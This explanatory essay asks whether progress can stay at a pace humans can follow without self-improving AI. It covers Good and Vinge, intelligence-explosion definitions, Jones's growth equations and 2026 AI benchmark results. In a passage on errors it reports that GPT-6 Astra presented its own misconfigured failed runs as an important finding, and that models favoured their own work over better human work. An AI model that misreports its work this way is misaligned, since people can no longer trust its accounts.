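# Whether technology can keep advancing at a pace humans can follow without self-improving AI

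## The question and its terms

Technological progress is the growth over time in what people know how to make and do. Until very recently, human researchers and engineers did nearly all of the work behind it, and their speed roughly limited how fast the world around them could change. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians and computer scientists have argued that this limit is temporary, because a machine that could do research as well as people could also do research on machines, and progress would then become too fast for people to follow. Others expect no such machine for a long time, or expect it to change the pace much less than its builders hope.

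### Good's argument and Vinge's

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would do it better than people do and could produce a machine better than itself. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

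The claim that the machine could improve on itself is sounder than it may look. The first ultraintelligent machine is presumably about the best its human designers could manage, so a better designer should be able to build a better one. But that gives only one improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good left implicit the need for the design step to repeat, with the first AI system building a second, the second building a third, and each being a better designer than its predecessor. The argument leaves open how large each improvement is and how long it takes, which is what most of the present dispute is about.

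Good expected ultraintelligent designers to produce all the later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made this unpredictability central to his thesis. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, gave the name "the Singularity" to the moment when technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, a point at which "our old models must be discarded". He reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". The intelligence might be a computer, a large network together with its users, a person closely linked to a computer, or a biologically improved human being. Vinge argued by analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection works, but people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Something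 that ran those mental trials much faster again would be as far from us as we are from other animals, and part of its work would be to create still more intelligent successors on a still shorter time scale.

The claim about prediction is much stronger than the claim about speed and does not follow from it. Vinge probably meant that extending past trends, which is how most people forecast technology, would stop working. He is unlikely to have meant that nothing could be known about life after the Singularity, since he went on to offer guesses about it. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century, but none was. Vinge said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not yet ended.

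Two further passages in Vinge's essay get less attention and matter more here. One is a recollection by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam of a talk with John von Neumann, about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" past which human affairs could not go on as we know them. Vinge noticed that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, with no superhuman intellect involved. In the other passage Vinge imagined that the Singularity never comes. Engineers fail to automate the design work that better hardware requires, and the performance of computers levels off. People end up with very powerful machines and no way to push them further. It would look like a golden age, he wrote, and it would also be "an end of progress". (He came back to the case in 2007, with a set of scenarios.)

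### Two questions, and three meanings of "human pace"

People often treat two different questions as one. The first is whether technology would keep advancing without self-improving AI. Vinge's stalled golden age belongs here, since he thought in 1993 that progress would stall. The second is whether people could follow the pace. In Ulam's recollection, von Neumann apparently doubted that they could, even with only humans doing the work. Answering one question doesn't settle the other. Progress without self-improving AI might continue and still be too fast for people to follow, while very capable AI might leave the pace roughly unchanged because steps such as drug trials would still take as long as they do now.

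"A pace people can follow" can mean three things. The first is that people do the research, so discovery moves at the speed of human work. The second is that people understand the results, whoever or whatever found them. A proof that only a computer has checked would fail this test, even if a mathematician had asked for it. The third is that institutions such as regulators, hospitals, courts and firms change their practices before the next development arrives.

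People can understand discoveries without making them or being able to act on them in time, and this has already happened in computer security. *When AI builds itself*, a report by the leading AI company Anthropic on its own work, says that its model Claude Mythos Preview searched important software for security flaws and found more than ten thousand serious ones within weeks. A competent programmer can usually understand any one of these flaws from a good description. But the organisations that maintain the software could not repair the flaws as fast as they were reported, so the bottleneck in defence moved from finding flaws to patching them.

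Institutions will fall further behind in some fields than in others. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, uses the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to each recipient. The same increase in research speed can therefore leave a society worse defended if causing harm takes less physical work than countering it.

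### What the technical terms mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do all human cognitive work, including research, about as well as people do. This is a less demanding standard than Good's, whose machine surpasses everyone at everything. AI might take over AI research before it reaches AGI. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it is mostly digital, success in it is easy to measure, and AI companies know it better than any other field.

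Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised the phrase in the 2000s, and its meaning now varies. Ord applies it even if people still do almost all the work or the gains quickly taper off. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Recursive self-improvement is already under way by Ord's definition but has not happened by Anthropic's, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether it has begun.

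Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, mostly avoid the phrase for this reason and define narrower terms. The first is *R&D automatability*, which means that AI can, by itself, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. The definition concerns what AI could do, so a company might still employ human researchers because a regulator requires it or new methods spread slowly.

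Their second term is *self-sustaining acceleration*, which means that AI systems are enough to make AI progress speed up without growth in outside inputs, chiefly human labour and the computing power used for training (called "compute"). The definition rules out growth in inputs because AI companies have been rapidly adding staff and chips, which could explain faster progress.

Good's "unquestionably" is wrong because one of these two terms can apply without the other, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AI does all AI research, each doubling in software quality doubles the amount of research it can do, and the first doubling takes twelve months. Ideas tend to get harder to find as a field matures, so suppose each doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the one before. Because AI can do twice as much research after the first doubling, the second takes nine months.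 The third takes a little under seven, and progress keeps accelerating. If each doubling instead needs three times as much research as the one before, the second takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven, so progress keeps slowing even though AI still does all the research.

Progress would stay steady if each doubling needed exactly twice as much research as the last, which is the dividing line between acceleration and slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues state the same condition in percentages. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. Acceleration sustains itself if a 1% rise in that efficiency, through all the feedback together, raises the rate of further improvements by more than 1%. Whether it does depends on how hard the remaining ideas are, and nobody can infer it from the share of the work that machines do.

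Full automation can also fall short because research needs compute and time as well as researchers. Training a leading model can take three months or longer, according to Chan and colleagues, however capable the AI doing the research is. And AI may speed up only some of the parts that a better model depends on. In that case, Cunningham and colleagues expect a "growth spurt" that ends when the parts it hasn't sped up limit further progress.

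The last term, *intelligence explosion*, has two definitions in use. Cunningham and colleagues use the strict mathematical one, in which AI capabilities become infinite in finite time. The accelerating case above has this property because its doubling times (twelve months, nine, six and three-quarters, and so on) never total more than forty-eight months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen in reality. The models are meant to fit only for a while, as a model of population growth fits only until the food runs out. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at any finite date. The strict definition would exclude such growth, even though it could overwhelm the people living through it.

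Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. This definition is vaguer, and they admit it is tricky to turn into a measurement, but it describes what people worry about. It also distinguishes an explosion from self-sustaining acceleration. An explosion that came from better software alone would have to include self-sustaining acceleration, but acceleration that was mild or soon ran out would not amount to an explosion.

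These terms all describe progress in AI, which is only one part of technology. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate on their own. Mathematics and software might then advance rapidly while messier fields kept their usual pace, and people in those fields might see little of the explosion for quite a while.

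### Where AI stands, and the five positions

As of December 2026, AI does a large and growing part of AI research, but people still set its direction. AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models had improved as much on benchmarks in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that such measures favour tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. In an experiment he cites, AI agents given research questions from unpublished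 human papers could build the apparatus for a study but did not change course when an approach had obviously failed. Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September that the feedback from AI to AI research was still too weak to sustain its own acceleration, but was getting stronger.

People who look at this evidence hold five main positions. Many economists think progress depends on a growing number of researchers and will slow when that number stops growing, unless machines can replace them. Sceptics about current AI think machines that could do so are decades away. Others expect slow progress even with such machines, because experiments, construction, regulation and the habits of organisations would hold it back. A fourth group, including Chan and colleagues, thinks automated AI research could push progress beyond a pace humans can follow, possibly within a few years. The fifth position,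 more a proposal than a forecast, is that governments and companies should choose to keep progress at a pace humans can follow, whatever the technology would allow.

Some people hold more than one of these views. Chan and colleagues, who take an explosion seriously, also want governments to develop ways to pace it. Vinge thought such restraint futile because every advance in automation brings so large a competitive advantage that banning it only ensures somebody else gets there first. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it.

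## Why progress has depended on more and more researchers

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. The number of researchers has grown much faster, to about 23 times its 1930 level by one widely used count. Economists who see researchers as the limiting input think income growth depended on this increase in researchers.

### Why a fixed number of researchers might not be enough

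Ideas differ from other goods in that any number of people can use the same one at once. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) illustrates this with computers. Giving a million workers a computer each takes a million computers, but they can all use a spreadsheet program that was written once. A new idea can therefore raise everyone's income, however many people there are, so average income depends on the total stock of ideas rather than on ideas per person. That stock grows because people do research.

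In the model that the economist Paul Romer published in 1990, a fixed number of researchers raises productivity by the same percentage every year, so steady growth doesn't require more of them. But the model also implies that twice as many researchers should make the economy grow twice as fast. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this does not fit the record of the industrial countries, where research had expanded greatly and growth had not sped up to match. He kept the idea that research drives growth but changed the equation that connects them.

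### Jones's equation

Economists call an equation of this kind an idea production function. It relates the amount of new technology to the research effort and to what people already know. Jones's version is:

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many improvements. If λ is below 1, they make less than twice as many, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as technology advances.

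The role of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of technology as a percentage:

(dA/dt)/A = L^λ / A^β

If β is zero, the bottom of the fraction is always 1, and a fixed number of researchers produces steady growth, as Romer assumed. If β is above zero, every advance in technology lowers the growth rate, and only adding researchers can keep it steady. When β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries make it easier to improve technology by a given absolute amount but harder to improve it by a given percentage. When β is above 1, they make both harder.

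The steady growth rate follows in a few steps. The growth rate stays constant only if the top and the bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the top grows at λn. If technology grows at a rate g, the bottom grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives:

g = λn/β

Growth also tends to return to this rate. When technology advances faster than λn/β, the bottom of the fraction grows faster than the top, so growth slows. When it advances more slowly, growth picks up. The rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are. Doubling the number of researchers once speeds up progress for a while and leaves the world with better technology than it would have had, but the growth rate eventually returns to where it was.

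Suppose λ is 1, β is 3.1 and the number of researchers grows by 4% a year. Technology then grows by 4/3.1, or about 1.3% a year. Now suppose the number of researchers stops growing. The top of the fraction is fixed while the bottom keeps rising, so the growth rate itself shrinks at the rate βg. If g is the growth rate on the day the number stops rising, the growth rate t years later is:

g/(1 + βgt)

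In this example βg is 4% a year, so growth halves to about 0.65% in 25 years and takes another 50 years to halve again. Technology never stops advancing, but after a century it is about 1.7 times as advanced as at the start, compared with 3.6 times if the number of researchers had kept growing.

The 25 years that growth takes to halve do not depend on β, which is convenient because β is hard to measure. While growth was steady, βg equalled λn, so the halving time is 1/(λn). With a higher β, growth would have been slower throughout but would take the same time to halve. If growth in the number of researchers slowed from 4% a year to 1%, rather than stopping, technology's growth would fall towards about 0.3% a year. Half of that fall would take about 22 years, by a formula that Jones gives for such cases.

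The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, or r. It is the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, r is about a third, so doubling all the research ever done would raise efficiency by about 25%.

### Chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether β is above zero. They divided a field's output of ideas by its number of researchers and called the result research productivity. They mostly measured output as the percentage growth of whatever the research was meant to improve. To count researchers, they divided research spending by researchers' wages, so that higher pay would not look like more research. If a fixed number of researchers could sustain steady growth, research productivity would stay level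 over time, but it fell in the fields they studied.

Computer chips are the clearest case. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or grown about 35% a year. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, an increase of about 6.7% a year. If λ is 1, dividing 6.7% by 35% gives a β of about 0.2.

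"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also examines yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat. Yields kept rising, but research on them expanded so much that the economist Charles Jones puts β at around 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans, which means research has to grow 6 or 7 times as fast as yields to keep them rising at a steady rate. For medicine, the paper compares the years of life saved by lower death rates from cancer and heart disease with the number of scientific articles or clinical trials on each disease. Research productivity fell in all of these medical comparisons, by factors ranging from 1.2 to 25. In data on individual firms, it fell by 8% to 10% a year.

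"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) measures technological progress across the whole economy by growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that economists can't attribute to more labour or capital. American TFP growth has been stable or falling since the 1930s, while the number of researchers has risen 23-fold. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year, so the country had to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

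These figures imply a β of about 3 for the whole economy, again if λ is 1. A 23-fold rise over some eighty years is about 4% a year, so the example above, with growth of 1.3%, is close to the American record. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) had earlier used growth of 4.2% a year in research and 1.61% in TFP, which gives a β of 2.6. This is a useful check but only partly independent, since Jones worked on both papers and both infer technology from TFP. Neither estimate separates β from λ. If duplication were common enough to make λ a half, β would be about 1.5 and their ratio would be the same.

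Doubling a technology again in the same amount of time takes 2^β times as much research. For chips, that is only about 15% more each time, which compounds to the eighteenfold rise over twenty doublings. For the whole economy it is about eight times as much, and for corn at least sixty. A technology can therefore improve quickly for decades while its ideas get harder to find, as long as the difficulty rises slowly and the number of researchers keeps growing.

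Bloom and colleagues found that steady progress requires more and more research. Progress did continue, because research effort grew enough to make up for the fall in research productivity. The essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* argues that people outside academic economics have tended to misread the paper as a prediction of stagnation. The economist Robert Gordon, however, does expect slower growth and has written of "the death of innovation".

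### Where the extra researchers came from

Over the past few generations, the number of researchers has grown faster than the population, but it can't do so forever. Jones calculates that population growth accounts for only about 20% of American economic growth since 1950. The rest came from more education, a better match between people and jobs, and a rising share of the world's workers doing research.

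All three sources run out. The share of people doing research can't go above 100%, and people can't keep spending more of their lives in school. Educating researchers better can't replace adding more of them. If each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive, a generation with twenty years of schooling is better at research than an unschooled one, but the next generation, with the same twenty years, is no more productive than the one before. Education alone could keep economies growing only if children whose parents had twice as much knowledge and skill learned twice as much per hour, and Jones finds essentially no evidence for that.

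The relevant number of researchers is the world's, because ideas cross borders. Singapore's growth, for example, depends partly on inventions from other countries. The worldwide number can keep rising for longer than the American figures suggest, since China and India have only recently begun to supply researchers in large numbers, and barriers have kept many women from becoming inventors. Even so, adding these researchers only postpones the slowdown.

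### Disputes over the measurements

*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, first disputes the definition of an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea in chip-making raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014 rather than falling 18-fold. Chips gained over a million times more transistors a year in 2014 than in 1971, with only 18 times as many researchers.

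The two results look contradictory, but Jones's equation gives both with the same β of 0.2. As chips improve, the number of transistors each researcher adds rises in proportion to A^0.8, while the percentage growth each researcher adds falls in inverse proportion to A^0.2. Whether it makes sense to call ideas "harder to find" depends on the definition, but under either one, a fixed number of researchers would take longer to achieve each doubling. Bloom and colleagues concede that they chose their definition for convenience, and that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be a more accurate title. That question is also more useful here, because people usually judge the pace of technology by how long it takes to double.

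The objection is stronger for medicine. Life expectancy has risen more or less in a straight line, so Bloom and colleagues measured it by years of life gained instead of percentage growth. Crop yields have also risen in a straight line, but for those they kept percentages. Guzey and colleagues object that if a definition makes past output flat, measured productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises. For one medical series, they show that a percentage definition gives a 1.9-fold fall in research productivity, while a logarithmic one, which assumes each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last, gives a 1.2-fold rise. So the claim that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere is weaker than it sounds, at least for medicine.

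Studies of single technologies can also miss the arrival of new ones. An economist who measured research on vacuum tubes might have found that ideas were running out, and missed the transistor. New inventions can make later ones easier by supplying tools and parts. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), Jones treats each new idea as a combination of old ones. Very good combinations are rare and get harder to beat, but the number of possible combinations grows so fast that the economy can still grow exponentially.

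Bloom and colleagues answer this worry with their figures for the whole economy, which cover new technologies as well as old. But those figures depend on total factor productivity (TFP), which Guzey and colleagues call a terrible measure of innovation. Economists can't observe TFP directly, and in *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) list what can change an estimate of it, including how economists value schooling, how they divide income between labour and capital, and whether they trust official output figures, which are seriously disputed for countries such as China. Correcting errors in TFP could make ideas look harder to find. If some growth came from workers moving into jobs that suited them better, then new ideas produced less of it, and the returns to research were even lower than they seem.

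Counting researchers is no easier. In computer chess, the relevant group might be the few people who write the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the smaller group grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so counting only that group makes ideas look harder to find. Progress also depends on research in other fields. The chess program Stockfish made a sudden jump in efficiency in 2020, when its developers adopted neural networks, and a count of chess programmers would leave out most of the research behind neural networks. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light but gave up because they could not add up the research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs behind it. The technologies they did report have tidy records and may be more mature than average.

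When Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to data, they often found that no measure of research effort predicted progress significantly better than assuming that research effort made no difference. The records are probably too short and noisy, and research effort and technology have both risen too smoothly, for statistics to separate cause from coincidence, so nobody takes this result to mean that researchers are useless. The estimate of 3.1 for β is therefore much less exact than it looks. We can be much more confident that β is above zero, because growth has not risen nearly in proportion to research effort.

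### Harder to find, or harder to use?

Research productivity may be falling for reasons other than ideas getting harder to find. The essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares the economy to a car that burns more and more fuel without accelerating any faster. Diminishing returns could explain this, but so could a fault in the car. An article in the magazine Asterisk suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. If so, researchers could be as inventive as ever, but firms would have more trouble turning their inventions into products that people buy.

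If institutions are the problem, reforming them could speed up technology without adding researchers. In that case, automated researchers might also help less than expected, because their inventions would have to pass through the same firms and markets.

Some of the evidence is hard to explain this way, because transistor counts and crop yields are physical measures, which market conditions affect much less than they affect TFP. A review published by the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that broader measures of American farm technology also show progress slowing, and that a changing climate and pests don't easily account for it. But research itself may be worse organised than it used to be, which would mean fewer improvements per researcher in the laboratory as well as in the market. Bloom and colleagues' ratio would also fall if good ideas were scarce, so it can't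 be used to separate the two causes. Institutions probably explain part of the decline, but to explain all of it they would have to be more than twenty times worse than in 1930, which is hard to believe.

### The same premise, opposite conclusions

If steady progress does need ever more research, machines might be able to supply it. In Jones's equation, L can include machines as well as people. If AI systems could do everything a researcher does, the research workforce could grow as fast as companies build and improve computers. With β at 3.1, growth of 31% a year in that workforce would eventually make technology grow by 10% a year instead of 1.3%. Jones allows that growth could speed up if machines replaced people in producing ideas. People who expect AI to push technology past a pace humans can follow think replacing researchers would matter so much because researchers are scarce.

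The essay *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing* draws the opposite lesson. It points out that every field of research has run into diminishing returns, and concludes that AI research will too, so no runaway can happen. That conclusion does not follow. The essay notes that microscopes and particle accelerators also helped the sciences that produced them, but those instruments made human researchers more productive without replacing any. No earlier field built new researchers. If AI research does, diminishing returns need not stop it from speeding up, and its returns may also be quite different from those of corn research.

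A better argument for continued slow progress is that machines may replace only part of what a researcher does. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that machines have improved at individual tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have. In its model, the tasks that people still do limit overall progress even after machines have taken over most of the others. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the research example that a computer can calculate very quickly, but a person still has to decide which hypothesis is worth testing. As long as that is true, the number of people who can make such decisions will limit progress. How long it stays true depends on how soon, if ever, AI can do a researcher's whole job.

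## The case that AI able to replace researchers is decades away

Most sceptics about current AI accept that a machine able to do a researcher's whole job would change the pace of progress, but they doubt that anyone knows how to build one. They argue first that today's systems lack some ability that research requires, and that training bigger models in the same way will not supply it. Second, they argue that the field therefore has to wait for a new idea, which could take decades. Current systems provide plenty of evidence on the first claim, but the second is much harder to test because nobody can predict when a discovery will come.

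### What the sceptics think is missing

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, thinks AI lacks the ability to learn something new from little experience. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) argued that large-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text, "has plateaued on true generalization". His explanation, reported in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, is that the field's focus on ever-larger models blurred the difference between memorised skill and intelligence, so a model could seem clever on familiar kinds of problem and be helpless with an unfamiliar one.

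Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta until late 2025, thinks language models can't reach human-level intelligence because text contains too little of what people and animals learn by watching and acting. He left Meta to start a company that builds "world models", which predict how an environment will change. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need explicit symbols and rules to reason reliably. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that machines will soon match the dexterity of human hands.

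Six academics, including the games and AI researcher Julian Togelius, make a broader argument in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, November 2026). Replying to Chan and colleagues' warning of an intelligence explosion, they call the expectation of AGI by the end of the decade "baseless". They argue that AI progress depends on better model designs, hardware, data and training environments, any of which could hold it up, and that it might also need a breakthrough in cognitive science. They also point out that nobody has a precise plan for reaching AGI, and that if people don't know how to build machines more intelligent than themselves, there is no reason to think their machines will know how.

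The possible bottlenecks are a good reason to be uncertain about when AGI will arrive, but they don't justify confidence that it is far off. Hattiangadi and colleagues need that confidence to conclude that any rational estimate of the risk of catastrophe should be minuscule. A missing plan also matters less in AI than in bridge-building. Engineers train models without designing each ability, so abilities often appear before anyone can explain them. At the end of 2024 nobody had a precise plan for getting AI to solve any of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, yet AI solved one in September 2026.

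Few of these sceptics say "decades". In January 2025 LeCun expected something better to replace language models within three to five years, which is compatible with AGI arriving soon afterwards.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

Chollet designed a series of tests around his argument, so it is easier to check than the others. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of short games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of the games, but the leading models of early 2026 could solve almost none. The best result that R&D World lists for them was 0.5%.

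In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to treating the higher score as the model's own (a "harness" is the software around a model). That objection matters when comparing different companies' models, but it matters less here because anyone using an AI as a researcher would give it the best software available.

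Astra also learned from less experience than people did. With OpenAI's software, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Its staff found that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules, written in a shorthand it invented as it played, and used those rules to plan its moves.

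This is strong evidence against the claim that AI needs far more practice than a person to learn something new. Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his AGI forecast, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). The plateau he described did not hold back AI as a whole, though he may still have been right about pretraining, since recent models also learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers and reason for much longer before they reply. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that the system builds symbolic models of its surroundings, as he had long recommended. But if the system learned to do so in training, engineers did not have to design the symbols in, which removes one supposed obstacle.

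OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, greeted the model with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Bauschard, 2026, *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*). ARC Prize disagrees. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and most research has neither. A game also ends quickly, while a researcher keeps learning for years. The gap between Astra's two scores suggests that it had trouble retaining what it had worked out. Better software closed that gap within a single game, but nobody has shown that it could do so over a researcher's career.

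### Freelance projects and office work

Many sceptics have long said that test scores do not carry over to real work. The best evidence on this comes from the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI launched in October 2025. It tests AI agents on real projects that freelancers have already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video, product design and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with the freelancer's, and the index is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* points out that this test is more realistic than two rival tests, because experts made up the tasks in those.

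The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. Scale AI found that 45.6% of the failed submissions were below the standard a client would accept, and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with truncated videos or empty folders. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the figure for the next-best models in its comparison.

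Better models account for only part of this rise. For the July results, the testers also gave the agents more than thirty professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise the first one's work. An employer could do the same, so the rise is real, but the 2.5% understated what AI could have done in 2025. The rise refutes the claim that progress on tests would leave paid work untouched. AI still falls short of professionals on most paid work, though, because a score of 41.3% means that the freelancer did better on almost six projects in ten.

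Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, has run a test closer to research than freelance design is, by trying to automate its own staff's work. The effort began in February 2026, when one of its researchers, Anson Ho, gave AI agents his regular tasks, as he described in *How close is AI to taking my job?*. The agents failed all of them, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) then tested AI on a collection of tasks that included graphic design and planning research. They graded the results against the checklist they would use for an employee, where a score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over.

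The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% in October. That score overstates how close they were to success, because a manager would have rejected every one of their results or sent it back, and the models may have met the easier requirements first. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In an earlier version of the test, Fable 5.1 made basic charts well enough that Epoch removed the task and now partly automates it.

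In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six newer models. None met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, even though the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. This supports the sceptics, because an employer who relied on the index would have thought the two models about equally useful. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" because it is much better at some things than at others (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

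### Errors, and work that is hard to check

A long-standing complaint about language models is that they are unreliable, and this should matter most in long projects. Suppose a project has a hundred steps and one wrong step ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish about 37% of such projects, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would finish about 90%. Small gains in accuracy can therefore turn a system that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

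Something like this has happened in software. METR estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024, according to *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026). But on the Remote Labor Index, models do no worse on projects that took people longer. Models still can't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, though they can finish hours of human coding work in minutes. So we can't use METR's trend or the arithmetic of accumulating errors to predict when AI will be able to do some other job.

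That arithmetic also assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. Human researchers make mistakes all the time but notice many of them, and current models are worse at noticing theirs. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Hong found in November that models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. The Remote Labor Index testers saw the same overconfidence, which is why they added the second agent.

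A related complaint is that AI does well only where a computer can check the answer. This is plausible because companies can train a model on millions of maths or programming problems that a program can score, but no program can reliably score a research plan or a design. The Center for AI Safety tried to build an automatic judge for freelance projects and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about older models. The judge then overestimated two newer models by factors of 2.3 and 2.9. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen. To discover this, a judge had to open the file in the right program and look around the model, which AI judges do badly for the same reasons that AI workers do.

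AI is improving at work that only people can judge, contrary to the strong version of this complaint. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which people judge, have risen about sixteenfold in thirteen months. But the weaker version, that AI is behind in such work, is correct. Marcus expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks, and Epoch's results support this. Research depends heavily on this kind of judgement, for instance in choosing which hypothesis to test.

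### Hands

Brooks's argument is about physical skill. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he pointed out that companies train humanoid robots on videos of people doing chores, and that video leaves out touch. A human hand has thousands of sensors for pressure and vibration. AI learned to handle speech and images from decades of recordings in suitable formats, but nobody has collected comparable data on touch. In January 2026 he predicted that robot hands in practical use would still be far worse than human ones after 2036.

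The results on games, freelance projects and office tasks are not evidence for or against Brooks's claim, because those tasks are all done on a computer. He may well be right. But AI research is done on a computer too, so clumsy robots would not stop AI from replacing AI researchers. They would be a bigger obstacle in chemistry or biology, where somebody has to carry out physical experiments.

### What researchers said when asked

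In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published the survey that sceptics cite most often. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

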